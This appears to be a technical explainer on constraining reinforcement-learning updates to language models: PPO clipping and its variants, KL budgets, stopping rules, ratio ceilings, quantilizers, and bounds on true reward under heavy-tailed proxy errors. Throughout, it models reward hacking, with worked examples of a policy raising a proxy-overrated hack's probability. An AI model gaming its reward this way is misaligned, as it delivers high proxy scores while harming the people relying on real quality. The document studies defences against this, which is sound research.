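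Like PPO, Qi and colleagues' method blocks only updates that would push the ratio further from 1, but it does so when the divergence between the two distributions already exceeds a threshold. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version compares the sampled token with all the others combined. The total variation is then the difference between the token's two probabilities. At a threshold of 0.1, this test would block a fall in the token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 and allow a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001, whereas clipping does the reverse.

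The simplified test never overstates the total variation, but it can understate it badly. If the sampled token keeps its probability while probability shifts among the other tokens, the measured change is zero. A version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about as well in training, which suggests that the underestimate rarely matters for stability. Like clipping, both versions only remove gradients and don't pull the policy back.

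To find out which updates cause training to collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on such a set. Their own algorithm nearly did, whereas methods with no cap collapsed despite the very low learning rates that are usual for language models. The researchers then changed one of the collapsing methods so that, when a response had a negative advantage, it blocked updates to any token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilised training, though such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse.

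Training stability also depended on how the program obtained the previous policy's probabilities. Large training systems generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Training was stable when Qi and colleagues measured change from the probabilities used to generate the responses, and collapsed when they used probabilities recomputed by the gradient software. In five larger experiments, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, models learned faster and did better on competition maths with their test than with clipping, which was often unstable. The reward model's score also rose faster with their test in two RLHF runs, but a higher proxy reward is not evidence of less hacking.

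*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clipping but makes the interval depend on the token's previous probability. The interval's limits are the highest and lowest ratios the token could have in any distribution within a divergence δ of the previous one. At each limit, the probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same factor, so the limit can be found by solving an equation with one unknown. For total variation, the limits are 1 ± δ/p for a token with previous probability p, as long as the resulting probability is valid. For KL divergence, BandPO solves the equation numerically.

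The table shows the range of probabilities each rule allows. Clipping uses ε = 0.2, and BandPO uses a divergence limit of 0.05 nats, measured in the same direction as in TRPO.

| Previous probability | Clipping | BandPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.002% to 7.8% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 35% to 65% |
| 99% | 79% to 100% | 92% to 99.998% |

BandPO gives rare tokens much more room to grow and restrains common ones more tightly. Meeting its limits is necessary but not sufficient for staying in the trust region, because a sampled token can stay within its range while the rest of the distribution moves too far. As in PPO, the gradient vanishes at the boundary, so the ratio can still cross it.

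Li and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy across three sets of competition maths problems. BandPO scored 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher than ordinary clipping, and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than Clip-Higher, a common variant that raises the upper limit to 1.28. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, settled at about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary clipping. That fits the explanation that fixed limits stop rare but useful tokens from becoming more common.

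### How small updates add up

All of these methods measure change from the previous policy, so none of them limits total drift. Under the quadratic approximation, divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights. If 100 updates of 0.01 nats all point in the same direction, the total change is 100 times as long as one step, and the divergence from the starting point is 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats. If the updates point in unrelated directions, the divergence is 1 nat. A hack that earns a high reward at every update pushes the policy the same way each time, so its drift is closer to the 100-nat case.

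The approximation holds only for moderate changes and assumes that F stays constant. It works well for a policy that chooses between an honest answer and a hack. About 13 updates of 0.01 nats can raise the hacking rate from 10% to 90%. The formula predicts a total divergence of 13² × 0.01 = 1.7 nats, and the exact value is 1.76. The approximation fails for larger changes, since even a policy that always hacks is only 2.3 nats from the starting policy.

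TRPO's constraint is especially loose for new behaviour. It averages over the previous policy's samples, which hardly ever include a rare hack, so a single update within a 0.01-nat limit could raise a hack's probability from one in a million to almost 1%. The cap allows such a jump, but training would seldom produce one, because the policy has to sample the hack before an update can reinforce it.

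Changes also add up along a response. The divergence between two policies over a whole response is the sum of their divergences at each token, so a single update that produces a divergence of 0.01 nats per token produces 5 nats over 500 tokens. Probability ratios multiply, so if every token in a 100-token response has a ratio of 1.2, which clipping allows, the whole response becomes 1.2^100, or about 8 × 10^7, times as probable.

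In a small RLHF experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model with GRPO, without a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The divergence rose steadily from about 0.25 at the start to 0.74 after 400 iterations. With PPO and a KL penalty, it levelled off at about 0.43. They call GRPO's rise a sign of over-optimisation, but they had no independent measure of quality, so the drift was not necessarily reward hacking.

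### Stopping at a threshold

The simplest cap on total drift is a stopping rule. At regular intervals, the program saves the weights, draws responses to a set of prompts and averages their log ratios to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref). Once the estimate exceeds the threshold, training ends, and the developers keep the last saved weights whose estimate was below it.

The program can also roll back to the earlier weights and continue with a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty, since repeating the same updates would cross the threshold again. This resembles the last step of a TRPO update, except that the program measures distance from the reference policy.

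Under a stopping rule, developers never release a policy that failed the test, but the test relies on an estimate of the KL divergence. If the log ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 8 nats, an average over 256 responses has a standard error of 0.5 nats. Developers who want to be fairly sure of staying under 10 nats should stop when the estimate reaches about 9.

The test also checks only the average divergence across prompts. A policy that averages 5 nats from the reference policy might have moved 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest. Even on a single prompt, a rare response can become much more likely with little increase in divergence. Raising the probability of a hack from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats.

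### A multiplier for a KL budget

A stopping rule accepts whichever policy training happens to reach first at the threshold. To keep improving the policy once it has used up its divergence budget B, developers can pose a constrained problem:

maximise the average r(x, y), subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ B

The standard method again uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, this time as a price on divergence:

average r(x, y) − λ × ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) − B )

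The program alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to increase this expression, which is ordinary training with a KL penalty of strength λ. Then it adjusts the price:

new λ = max( 0, λ + α × (KL − B) )

The step size α sets how fast λ reacts. With a budget B of 10 nats, α = 0.001 and a measured divergence of 14 nats, λ rises by 0.004. If holding the policy at 10 nats takes a λ of 0.05, the program needs 13 such adjustments to reach that value from zero, and the policy is over budget the whole time. λ may then overshoot, in which case the divergence falls below the budget, λ declines and the policy goes over budget again. A smaller α damps these swings but lets each overrun last longer.

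Unlike β under the adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues, the multiplier λ can change at any speed, and it can reach zero if the policy stays under the budget B for long enough. If training settles, either the divergence equals the budget or λ is zero and the limit has no effect. Until then, the budget holds only on average over many updates. Developers who need a firm limit can add a stopping rule set slightly above B.

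### A ceiling on the probability ratio

A stricter kind of cap limits the ratio for every response separately:

π(y) ≤ C × π_ref(y) for every y

The cap applies to each response separately, so small changes elsewhere can't offset a large change in a rare response. With C = 100, a one-in-a-million hack can't become more common than one in 10,000, whatever its proxy reward. The cap also limits the KL divergence, because that is an average of log ratios and none of them can exceed ln C. With C = 100, the divergence can't exceed 4.6 nats. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee small ratios. The hack that produced a divergence of only 0.08 nats had a ratio of 10,000.

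Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a decision rule with this property. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected score, takes the top fraction q as weighted by a trusted base distribution, and draws one of them at random from that distribution, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring action. With q = 0.01, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as probable and all the others drop to zero. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. Any guarantee about the true reward also depends on how much harm the base distribution's own actions do.

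For a language model, the reference policy can serve as the base distribution. The program draws N responses from it, scores them with the proxy reward and returns one of the k best at random. No response can then be more than N/k times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and this ceiling holds exactly for finite N. A response y appears on average N × π_ref(y) times among the N draws, and the program returns each copy with a probability of at most 1/k. Drawing 1,000 responses and choosing among the best ten therefore gives a ceiling of C = 100. Always returning only the best response gives a ceiling of N.

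This method involves no training, but it requires extra computation for every answer the system gives. Enforcing the same ceiling on a policy trained by gradients is harder. The program could block updates to responses whose ratio has passed C, but ratios could still exceed the limit, as they can with PPO's clipping. The program can enforce the cap exactly during generation by running the trained policy and the reference policy side by side and multiplying the ratios of the tokens chosen so far. If this running product is R, the program limits the next token's probability to C/R times its reference probability and moves any excess to other tokens. The product can then never exceed C, but the system has to keep running the reference policy after training ends.

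Response length affects the total-drift caps differently. A policy that drifts by 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats from the reference policy over a 500-token summary, and 400 nats over a 20,000-token chain of reasoning. A budget that suits the summary would allow almost no change in the reasoning. Developers can set the budget per token instead, which keeps stopping rules and multipliers practical for long outputs but lets the total drift grow with length. A ratio ceiling can't be relaxed this way without losing its meaning. With C = 100, the ratios over 20,000 tokens can multiply to no more than 100, an average increase of about 0.02% per token. Selecting among complete responses avoids dividing that allowance between tokens, but requires generating at least 100 full chains of reasoning for each answer.

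## Do a penalty and a cap on the same divergence give the same policy?

In theory, they do. For every KL budget small enough to restrict the policy, exactly one penalty coefficient β gives the same optimal policy. But the proof assumes ideal training, and in real runs the choice between a penalty and a cap can matter a great deal.

### Why each budget matches one β

Take a single prompt and the capped problem, which is to maximise the average proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ B. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. KL divergence is convex, so if two policies are within the budget, any mixture of their probabilities is too. The reference policy has a divergence of zero, which is comfortably inside the budget. For a problem with these features, a standard result in convex optimisation (Slater's condition) guarantees that there is a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for which the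 best policy within the budget also maximises the expression used in the multiplier method:

average r − λ × ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) − B )

The term λ × B is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Without it, the expression is the penalised objective with β = λ. The best policy under the cap therefore has the same formula as under the penalty, π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z, and the budget determines β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this solution is unique when each prompt has its own budget. Mroueh (2024) gives the same formula for a budget averaged over prompts in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*.

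Conversely, the optimal policy for a given β is also optimal under a cap set at exactly its divergence. If another policy within that cap earned more reward, its penalty would be no larger, so it would score higher on the penalised objective and the first policy would not be optimal for β.

Each value of β corresponds to a different budget, because the optimal policy's divergence rises as β falls. Lee (2020), in *Advanced Policies*, derives the rate for a single policy-improvement step, and the same calculation applies here: the derivative of the divergence with respect to 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the policy's rewards. This is positive unless every response the policy gives earns the same reward. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, and the divergence approaches ln(1/p), where p is their total probability under the reference policy. A larger budget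 doesn't restrict the policy, so its multiplier is zero, which is the same as having no penalty.

*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a third version of the problem, in which developers minimise the divergence subject to a minimum average reward. This gives the same formula, with 1/β as the multiplier. Developers can therefore fix the penalty weight β, the divergence or the average reward, and each choice determines the other two.

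The match holds only if the penalty and the cap restrict the same quantity. A ceiling on every response's probability ratio, for example, doesn't correspond to any KL penalty. Some methods combine restrictions on different quantities. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) keep the KL penalty and add a cap on how far the model's mix of expressed perspectives may differ from a target. The best policy then changes how often each perspective appears, but within each perspective the responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the KL penalty alone.

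The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt, that training reaches the optimum, and that the normaliser Z is finite. Z is always finite if responses have a maximum length. Without one, it can in theory be infinite when extreme rewards are too common, which is the heavy-tailed case that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies.

Under these assumptions, neither the penalty nor the cap protects better against a faulty proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge", because training still maximises the same faulty proxy within the limit.

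### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three types of response: a plain answer, a good answer and a hack that the proxy overrates. The last two columns give the optimal policy at β = 1, first with the proxy rewards shown and then with those rewards doubled.

| Response | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, proxy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 0 | 0 | 75.7% | 44.2% |
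| Good answer | 9.9% | 1 | 1 | 22.6% | 35.9% |
| Hack | 0.1% | 3 | −2 | 1.7% | 19.8% |

Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r) gives 0.900, 0.269 and 0.020, which add up to Z = 1.189. Dividing these by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, shown in the table. The KL divergence is the average proxy reward divided by β, minus ln Z, or 0.277 − 0.173 = 0.104 nats. The average true reward rises from 0.097 under the reference policy to 0.193 under the optimal policy, so training has helped despite the faulty proxy.

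Suppose the proxy rewards double to 0, 2 and 6 while β stays at 1. The three products become 0.900, 0.732 and 0.403, and Z rises to 2.035. The divergence is 1.908 − 0.710 = 1.198 nats, and the average true reward falls to −0.037, which is worse than before training. The proxy's ranking of the responses and the relative size of its errors are unchanged.

With a cap of 0.104 nats instead, doubling the proxy rewards would not change the optimal policy. The multiplier would rise from 1 to 2, so r/β would stay the same for every response, and the true reward would stay at 0.193. But a cap would also leave a bad policy unchanged. With a budget of 1.198 nats, the true reward would be −0.037 with or without the doubling.

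### Unknown or changing reward scales

The main practical argument for a cap is that the scale of the reward doesn't affect it. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), which introduced an algorithm mostly used to control robots, replaced its penalty with a hard constraint because the relative scale of the reward and the divergence is arbitrary, which makes the penalty coefficient hard to choose. *SPO* (2024), on a related algorithm that plans ahead by sampling, chose a hard constraint for the same reason.

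Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) add in *Trust-PCL* that the right coefficient changes during training, because a policy's rewards change as it improves. Their method lets developers choose the divergence, then uses the exponential formula to estimate the coefficient that would produce it. The derivation assumes a predictable environment with a single starting state, but the method still worked well on simulated control tasks that didn't meet these assumptions.

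All three methods measure divergence from a recent policy. Total drift is divergence from a fixed reference policy, so the β that matches a given budget stays the same as long as the reward function does. That β changes if developers retrain the reward model partway through, or if the program keeps dividing rewards by their current standard deviation. Suppose the policy's responses become more alike in quality and the standard deviation of their scores falls from 1 to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every difference in reward relative to the start of training, which has the same effect as halving β.

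In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then scored the same responses with all ten. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of a preferred response's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the dataset. Some of this variance is harmless, because a constant added to every response's reward cancels out in Z and affects neither a penalty nor a cap. Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. The variance of the difference between the preferred and the rejected response averaged 2.4 on chat prompts but 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

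A cap corrects for the part of this variation that comes from one model using a wider scale than another, but not for the part that comes from models ranking responses differently. Rescaling the rewards once before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives a penalty much of the same benefit.

### One budget per prompt or one average

A penalty with a single coefficient β corresponds to a cap on the divergence averaged over all prompts. Mroueh, Wang et al. and Banerjee et al. all define the capped problem this way. A separate cap on each prompt generally gives a different policy, because one shared coefficient produces a different divergence on each prompt. Lee makes the same point about individual states.

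Suppose half of the prompts are like the worked example and the other half are identical except that their proxy rewards are twice as large. With a penalty of β = 1, the policy moves 0.10 nats on the first half and 1.20 on the second, for an average of 0.65. A cap of 0.65 nats on the average gives the same policy, with an average true reward of 0.08. A cap of 0.65 nats on each prompt lets the policy move further on the first half and less far on the second, which gives a true reward of 0.13 on both. A penalty would need a β of 0.58 on the first half and 1.16 on the second to give the same result.

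Caps on individual prompts therefore work better when the proxy's largest scores are its least reliable, because they stop the policy from concentrating most of its total change on the prompts where scores are most inflated. If the larger scores reflect real improvements, a cap on average divergence or a penalty is better, because it allows more change where change helps more. Individual caps are also harder to enforce, because training usually samples only a handful of responses to each prompt, too few to estimate that prompt's divergence.

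### Divergence that earns nothing

A penalty acts as soon as the policy moves away from the reference policy, whereas a cap has no effect until the policy reaches the limit, so training maximises the raw proxy reward until then. This difference does not affect the optimal policy, but most training runs end before reaching it.

A penalty works better than a cap when a run ends before the policy has used up its budget, the divergence that the cap allows. Sampling noise and the model's shared weights change many features of its responses that don't affect the reward. A penalty gradually reverses these changes because they increase the penalty without increasing the reward. A cap leaves them in place until the budget runs out, and by then they have used up part of it. If the budget is too large to restrict the policy, the cap gives no protection, however long training lasts. In the worked example,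 a policy that always hacks is ln(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats from the reference policy, so a budget of 7 nats would permit it.

### Training that stops before the optimum

Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network rather than choosing the probabilities directly, and the objective is no longer concave in those weights, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes. The same weights also determine the model's responses to every prompt, so changing its responses to one prompt affects its responses to others. The set of policies the model can reach may then have gaps, leaving some budgets with no matching β.

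For a simple case, suppose training can reach only three policies:

| Policy | Divergence from reference | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 nats | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1 nat | 0.3 |
| Distant | 2 nats | 1 |

A cap of 1 nat selects the intermediate policy, but no penalty does, because the intermediate policy beats the reference policy only when β is below 0.3 and beats the distant one only when β is above 0.7. As the developers lower β past 0.5, the best policy jumps from 0 to 2 nats. The multiplier method for enforcing a budget has the same problem because it applies an ordinary penalty at any given moment, so it may swing between the reference and distant policies without settling. A stopping rule can keep the intermediate policy if training passes through it. Gaps like these favour a cap if the program enforces it directly.

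Stopping early also changes which policy the developers get at a given divergence. If the program could set the three probabilities in the worked example freely and followed the natural gradient (the direction TRPO uses), the policy would pass through the optimum for each β in turn, even without a penalty. Stopping at 0.104 nats would give exactly the optimal policy for β = 1. This may help explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

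The ordinary policy gradient takes a different route because it changes common responses, which the policy samples more often, faster than rare ones. In the worked example, small exact steps along this gradient reach 0.104 nats with the good answer at 25.8% and the hack at 0.15%, compared with 1.7% at the optimum. The true reward is 0.26, higher than the optimum's 0.19, because training stops before the policy uses the hack much. With a penalty at β = 1, training would continue until the hack reached 1.7%. The cap does better here only because the hack started out rare. If the reference policy had given the hack 9.9% of the time and the good answer 0.1%, early stopping would have made the hack more common and barely changed how often the policy gave the good answer.

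A cap therefore limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. A policy could also use the whole 0.104 nats to make the hack more likely, raising its probability to 3.9%, for a true reward of 0.02. Yang and colleagues prove a partial safeguard. If a policy is within the cap and its proxy reward is within ε of the best possible, it is at most ε/β nats from the optimal policy. In the worked example, the policy that uses all of the allowed divergence on the hack falls short of the best proxy reward by 0.066 and is 0.066 nats from the optimum, yet it loses most of the true reward. The bound is also loose when β is small. At β = 0.005, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a distance of 2 nats.

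If training stops before it converges, a fixed β doesn't limit how far the model has moved, so a directly enforced cap is the better choice for developers who need to know that limit. The theory doesn't establish which form will give the higher true reward.

Evidence on limits for single updates shows that the choice between a penalty and a cap can matter in practice. He and colleagues attribute the weaker results of standard PPO to its hard limit on each update, which can't be traded off against distance from the reference policy. Adding a penalty on distance from the previous policy helped whether or not they kept the clipping. By the duality argument, replacing an exact limit with its equivalent penalty should change nothing at the optimum. But clipping is not an exact limit, so the result favours penalties over PPO's clipping more clearly than over caps in general.

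### Noisy estimates of divergence

The theory treats the KL divergence as a known number, but training programs usually have to estimate it from samples. Dierking and colleagues avoided sampling error by training on multiple-choice questions, where the program can add up the exact probabilities of all the permitted answers.

Noise in the divergence estimate is a bigger problem for a cap than for a penalty. With a correctly implemented penalty, errors in the log ratios enter the gradient in proportion to their size, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel over many updates. A stopping rule compares the estimate with the limit at each check, so one overestimate can end the run. At the optimum of the worked example, the log ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.55 nats, about five times the divergence. An average over 256 responses therefore has a standard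 error of 0.034 nats, a third of the limit. Suppose a policy's true divergence stays two standard errors below the limit while the program checks it 30 times on fresh samples. Each check has a 2.3% chance of wrongly stopping the run, so the chance of a wrong stop somewhere in the 30 checks is about 50%.

Developers can reduce the problem by drawing more samples for each check or by requiring several high estimates in a row, but waiting for more estimates lets a policy that really is over the limit continue for longer. Methods that adjust β to keep the divergence near a target lie between a penalty and a cap. When Schulman and colleagues tested the penalty variant of PPO, updates rarely landed far from the target divergence, and the coefficient quickly adjusted when they did.

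### Choosing the limit

A budget in nats, unlike β, doesn't depend on the units of the reward, but it is still difficult to choose. In the worked example, the true reward peaks at 0.20 with a budget of about 0.2 nats, or β = 0.8. Beyond about 0.76 nats, it is lower than before training. The proxy reward rises throughout, so developers can't use it to find either point. To find the best budget, they need some estimate of the true reward at different divergences, and with that estimate they could choose β just as well.

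A budget that works for one model may not work for another. Suppose the reference policy gave the hack 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the plain answer 89.1%. The budget of 0.104 nats, which had doubled the true reward, would now reduce it from 0.079 to 0.032. A penalty with β = 1 would reduce it further, to −0.10.

Developers can adjust β to bring the divergence close to a target, a practice *Catastrophic Goodhart* described as common in 2024, but they still have to choose the target.

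## What does limiting divergence guarantee about the true reward?

Limiting divergence guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the proxy rarely makes large errors on the reference policy's own responses. How rare these errors must be depends on the type of limit. A KL limit bounds the damage if large errors are extremely rare, a chi-squared limit bounds it if the errors have a finite variance, and a cap on probability ratios bounds it if they have a finite mean. None of these limits gives much protection against a hack that the reference policy already uses often.

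### How much error a policy can collect

Write X(y) for the proxy's error on a response y, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. A policy's average true reward is its average proxy reward minus its average error, so, measured from the reference policy,

true gain = proxy gain − extra error

The extra error is the average of X under the trained policy minus its average under the reference policy, so an error that is the same for every response cancels out. The training program reports the proxy gain, so an upper bound on the extra error gives a lower bound on the true gain.

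| Error under the reference policy | What developers limit | The extra error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within a range of width R | KL divergence | R × √(KL / 2) |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | KL divergence | σ × √(2 KL) |
| Has standard deviation s | Chi-squared divergence χ² | s × √χ² |
| Has a finite mean | Probability ratio, at most C | Mean error of the worst 1/C of responses, minus the overall mean |

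*Sub-Gaussian* means, roughly, that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The KL bounds follow from the optimum of the penalised objective. If the error itself were the reward, no policy could score above that optimum, which works out to β ln Z. With t written for 1/β, this means that for every positive t

average of X under π ≤ ( KL + ln( average of exp(tX) under π_ref ) ) / t

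If the error is sub-Gaussian, the logarithm is at most t times the mean error plus t²σ²/2, and choosing the best t gives the bound σ√(2 KL). An error with range R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which gives the first row of the table.

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio instead of taking its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

The χ² divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, where ρ is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. If X is the error on a response, the extra error from training is the average of (ρ − 1) × (X − mean of X) over the same responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of X over those responses.

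A ratio ceiling C lets the policy give each response at most C times its reference probability, so the worst case can be found directly, without an inequality. The policy with the most error gives the worst responses C times their reference probability until it has no probability left to assign. It then samples only from the worst 1/C of the reference policy's responses, and the mean error of that fraction is finite whenever the overall mean is.

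The three measures differ widely for the earlier hack, whose probability rose from one in a million to 1%. That change has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but a probability ratio of 10,000 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100. If the proxy overrates the hack by 1,000 points and makes no other errors, the change adds 10 points of error. A KL budget of 0.1 nats permits this, whereas a chi-squared budget of 0.1 would limit the added error to about 0.3 points.

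All of these bounds depend on facts about the error that developers may not know. In this example, the error's true standard deviation is 1, but a sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy has only a 1% chance of including the overrated one. If the sample misses it, developers would measure a standard deviation of zero.

### The three limits on one example

The earlier prompt has a plain answer, a good answer and a hack. The reference policy gives the hack 0.1% of the time, and the proxy scores it 3 when its true reward is −2. With a ratio ceiling of 5, the hack can reach 0.5% and the good answer 49.5%, which puts the resulting policy 0.51 nats from the reference policy. The table compares this policy with those that earn the most proxy reward under a KL cap and under a chi-squared cap, with each cap set so that its policy is also 0.51 nats away.

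| Limit | Good answer | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL cap | 32.7% | 8.4% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Chi-squared cap | 48.4% | 1.4% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Ratio ceiling of 5 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The KL cap gives the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward because it lets the policy multiply the hack's probability by 84. The ceiling applies equally to all responses, so most of the added probability has to go to the good answer, which was already common enough to gain that much without exceeding the ceiling.

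The KL and chi-squared bounds also give different guarantees. At β = 1, the KL-penalised policy gains 0.175 in proxy reward. Because the proxy's error has a range of 5, the KL bound allows an extra error of 1.14, which is far more than the gain, so it can't guarantee that the true reward improved. The chi-squared bound allows an extra error of only 0.105 for the same policy, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.07, and the measured rise was 0.096.

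This advantage depends on the hack being rarer than the good answer. If the reference policy gave the hack 9.9% of the time and the good answer 0.1%, the true reward would be about −1 under either the ceiling of 5 or a KL cap of 0.51 nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. The average of exp(tX) is then infinite for every positive t, so the KL bound sets no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that no better bound exists. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit.

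The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of all responses whose error is above some threshold. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 points to the average error and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 15 points but only 0.0003 nats. Using more extreme hacks requires less divergence for the same gain because the policy needs them less often. If the chance of an error above x were e^−x, both changes would add about 10 points and about 10 nats.

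A KL penalty fails here because the penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the value of β. The outcome then depends on how training proceeds. According to the paper, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than the divergence is to shrink to zero.

A KL cap fails because the proxy reward has no maximum within the cap. If the true reward is light-tailed, the cap limits how much the true reward can rise, and the researchers expect it to end up near its starting value. They argue that a policy at the cap can increase its proxy reward by making its hacks more severe, and that it stays within the cap by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They don't prove this. A policy could also use nearly all of its allowed divergence to improve real quality and the small remainder for extreme hacks, and its proxy reward could be just as large. It is therefore safer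 to conclude that the cap leaves the true reward undetermined.

Chi-squared limits block the construction above. Its two versions have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so the more extreme hack now has the larger divergence. When the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, only the ratio ceiling gives a bound.

Selecting responses by their score can fail in the same way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers a system that accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This is consistent with the guarantee for ratio ceilings, which depends on a fixed maximum ratio. As the threshold rises, the system accepts a smaller fraction of responses, so the largest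 ratio grows without limit.

### What light tails guarantee

The prospects for true reward are much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, the KL-penalised optimum can reach any level of true reward with a small enough β.

If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at 4 nats gains 4 points of proxy reward, 2 of which are true reward. The sub-Gaussian bound limits the extra error to 2.8 points, so developers who didn't know that the two were independent could still count on a true gain of at least 1.2 points.

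To see which case real reward models fall into, the researchers tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat as well. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that produced the best such sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. KL divergence worked well as a deterrent because the sequence was so improbable under Llama.

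These tests covered two small models from 2023 and an optimiser that searched only a tiny part of the space. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The relevant property is therefore how common extreme scores are within the range that training can reach.

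If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the true reward rose and then fell in the experiments. The researchers blame dependence between error and quality. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the true reward back to average. A reward model trained on few excellent responses could plausibly have a worse version of this problem.

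### A scale from KL to the ratio ceiling

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, fill the gap between the two extremes with *Rényi divergence*:

D_α = ln( Σ π(y)^α / π_ref(y)^(α−1) ) / (α − 1)

The order α sets how heavily the measure weights large ratios. As α approaches 1, D_α becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α approaches infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the policy that moved 1% of its probability onto a one-in-a-million response, these three values are 0.08, 4.6 and 9.2.

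The bound covers rewards whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and distributions with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed. For any α above 1, capping D_α at ε limits the rise in average reward to at most a constant times (ε + another constant)^(1/θ). When ε is large, doubling it multiplies the bound by about 1.4 if θ = 2 and by about 4 if θ = 0.5. A similar bound applies to choosing the best of N responses, and it grows like (ln N)^(1/θ).

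As stated, the theorem limits the *proxy* reward. That rules out unlimited inflation but doesn't guarantee any true gain, since a policy with a modest proxy reward can still be hacking. If the error has tails of this kind, the same inequality limits the error too, which does support a guarantee about the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails like the 1/x³ above, which are heavier than exp(−x^θ) for every θ. For those, developers would need the simpler bounds based on variance or on the worst fraction of responses.

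Under a KL limit, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the factor is proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, so one enormous score has much less influence. Responses below the threshold get no probability.

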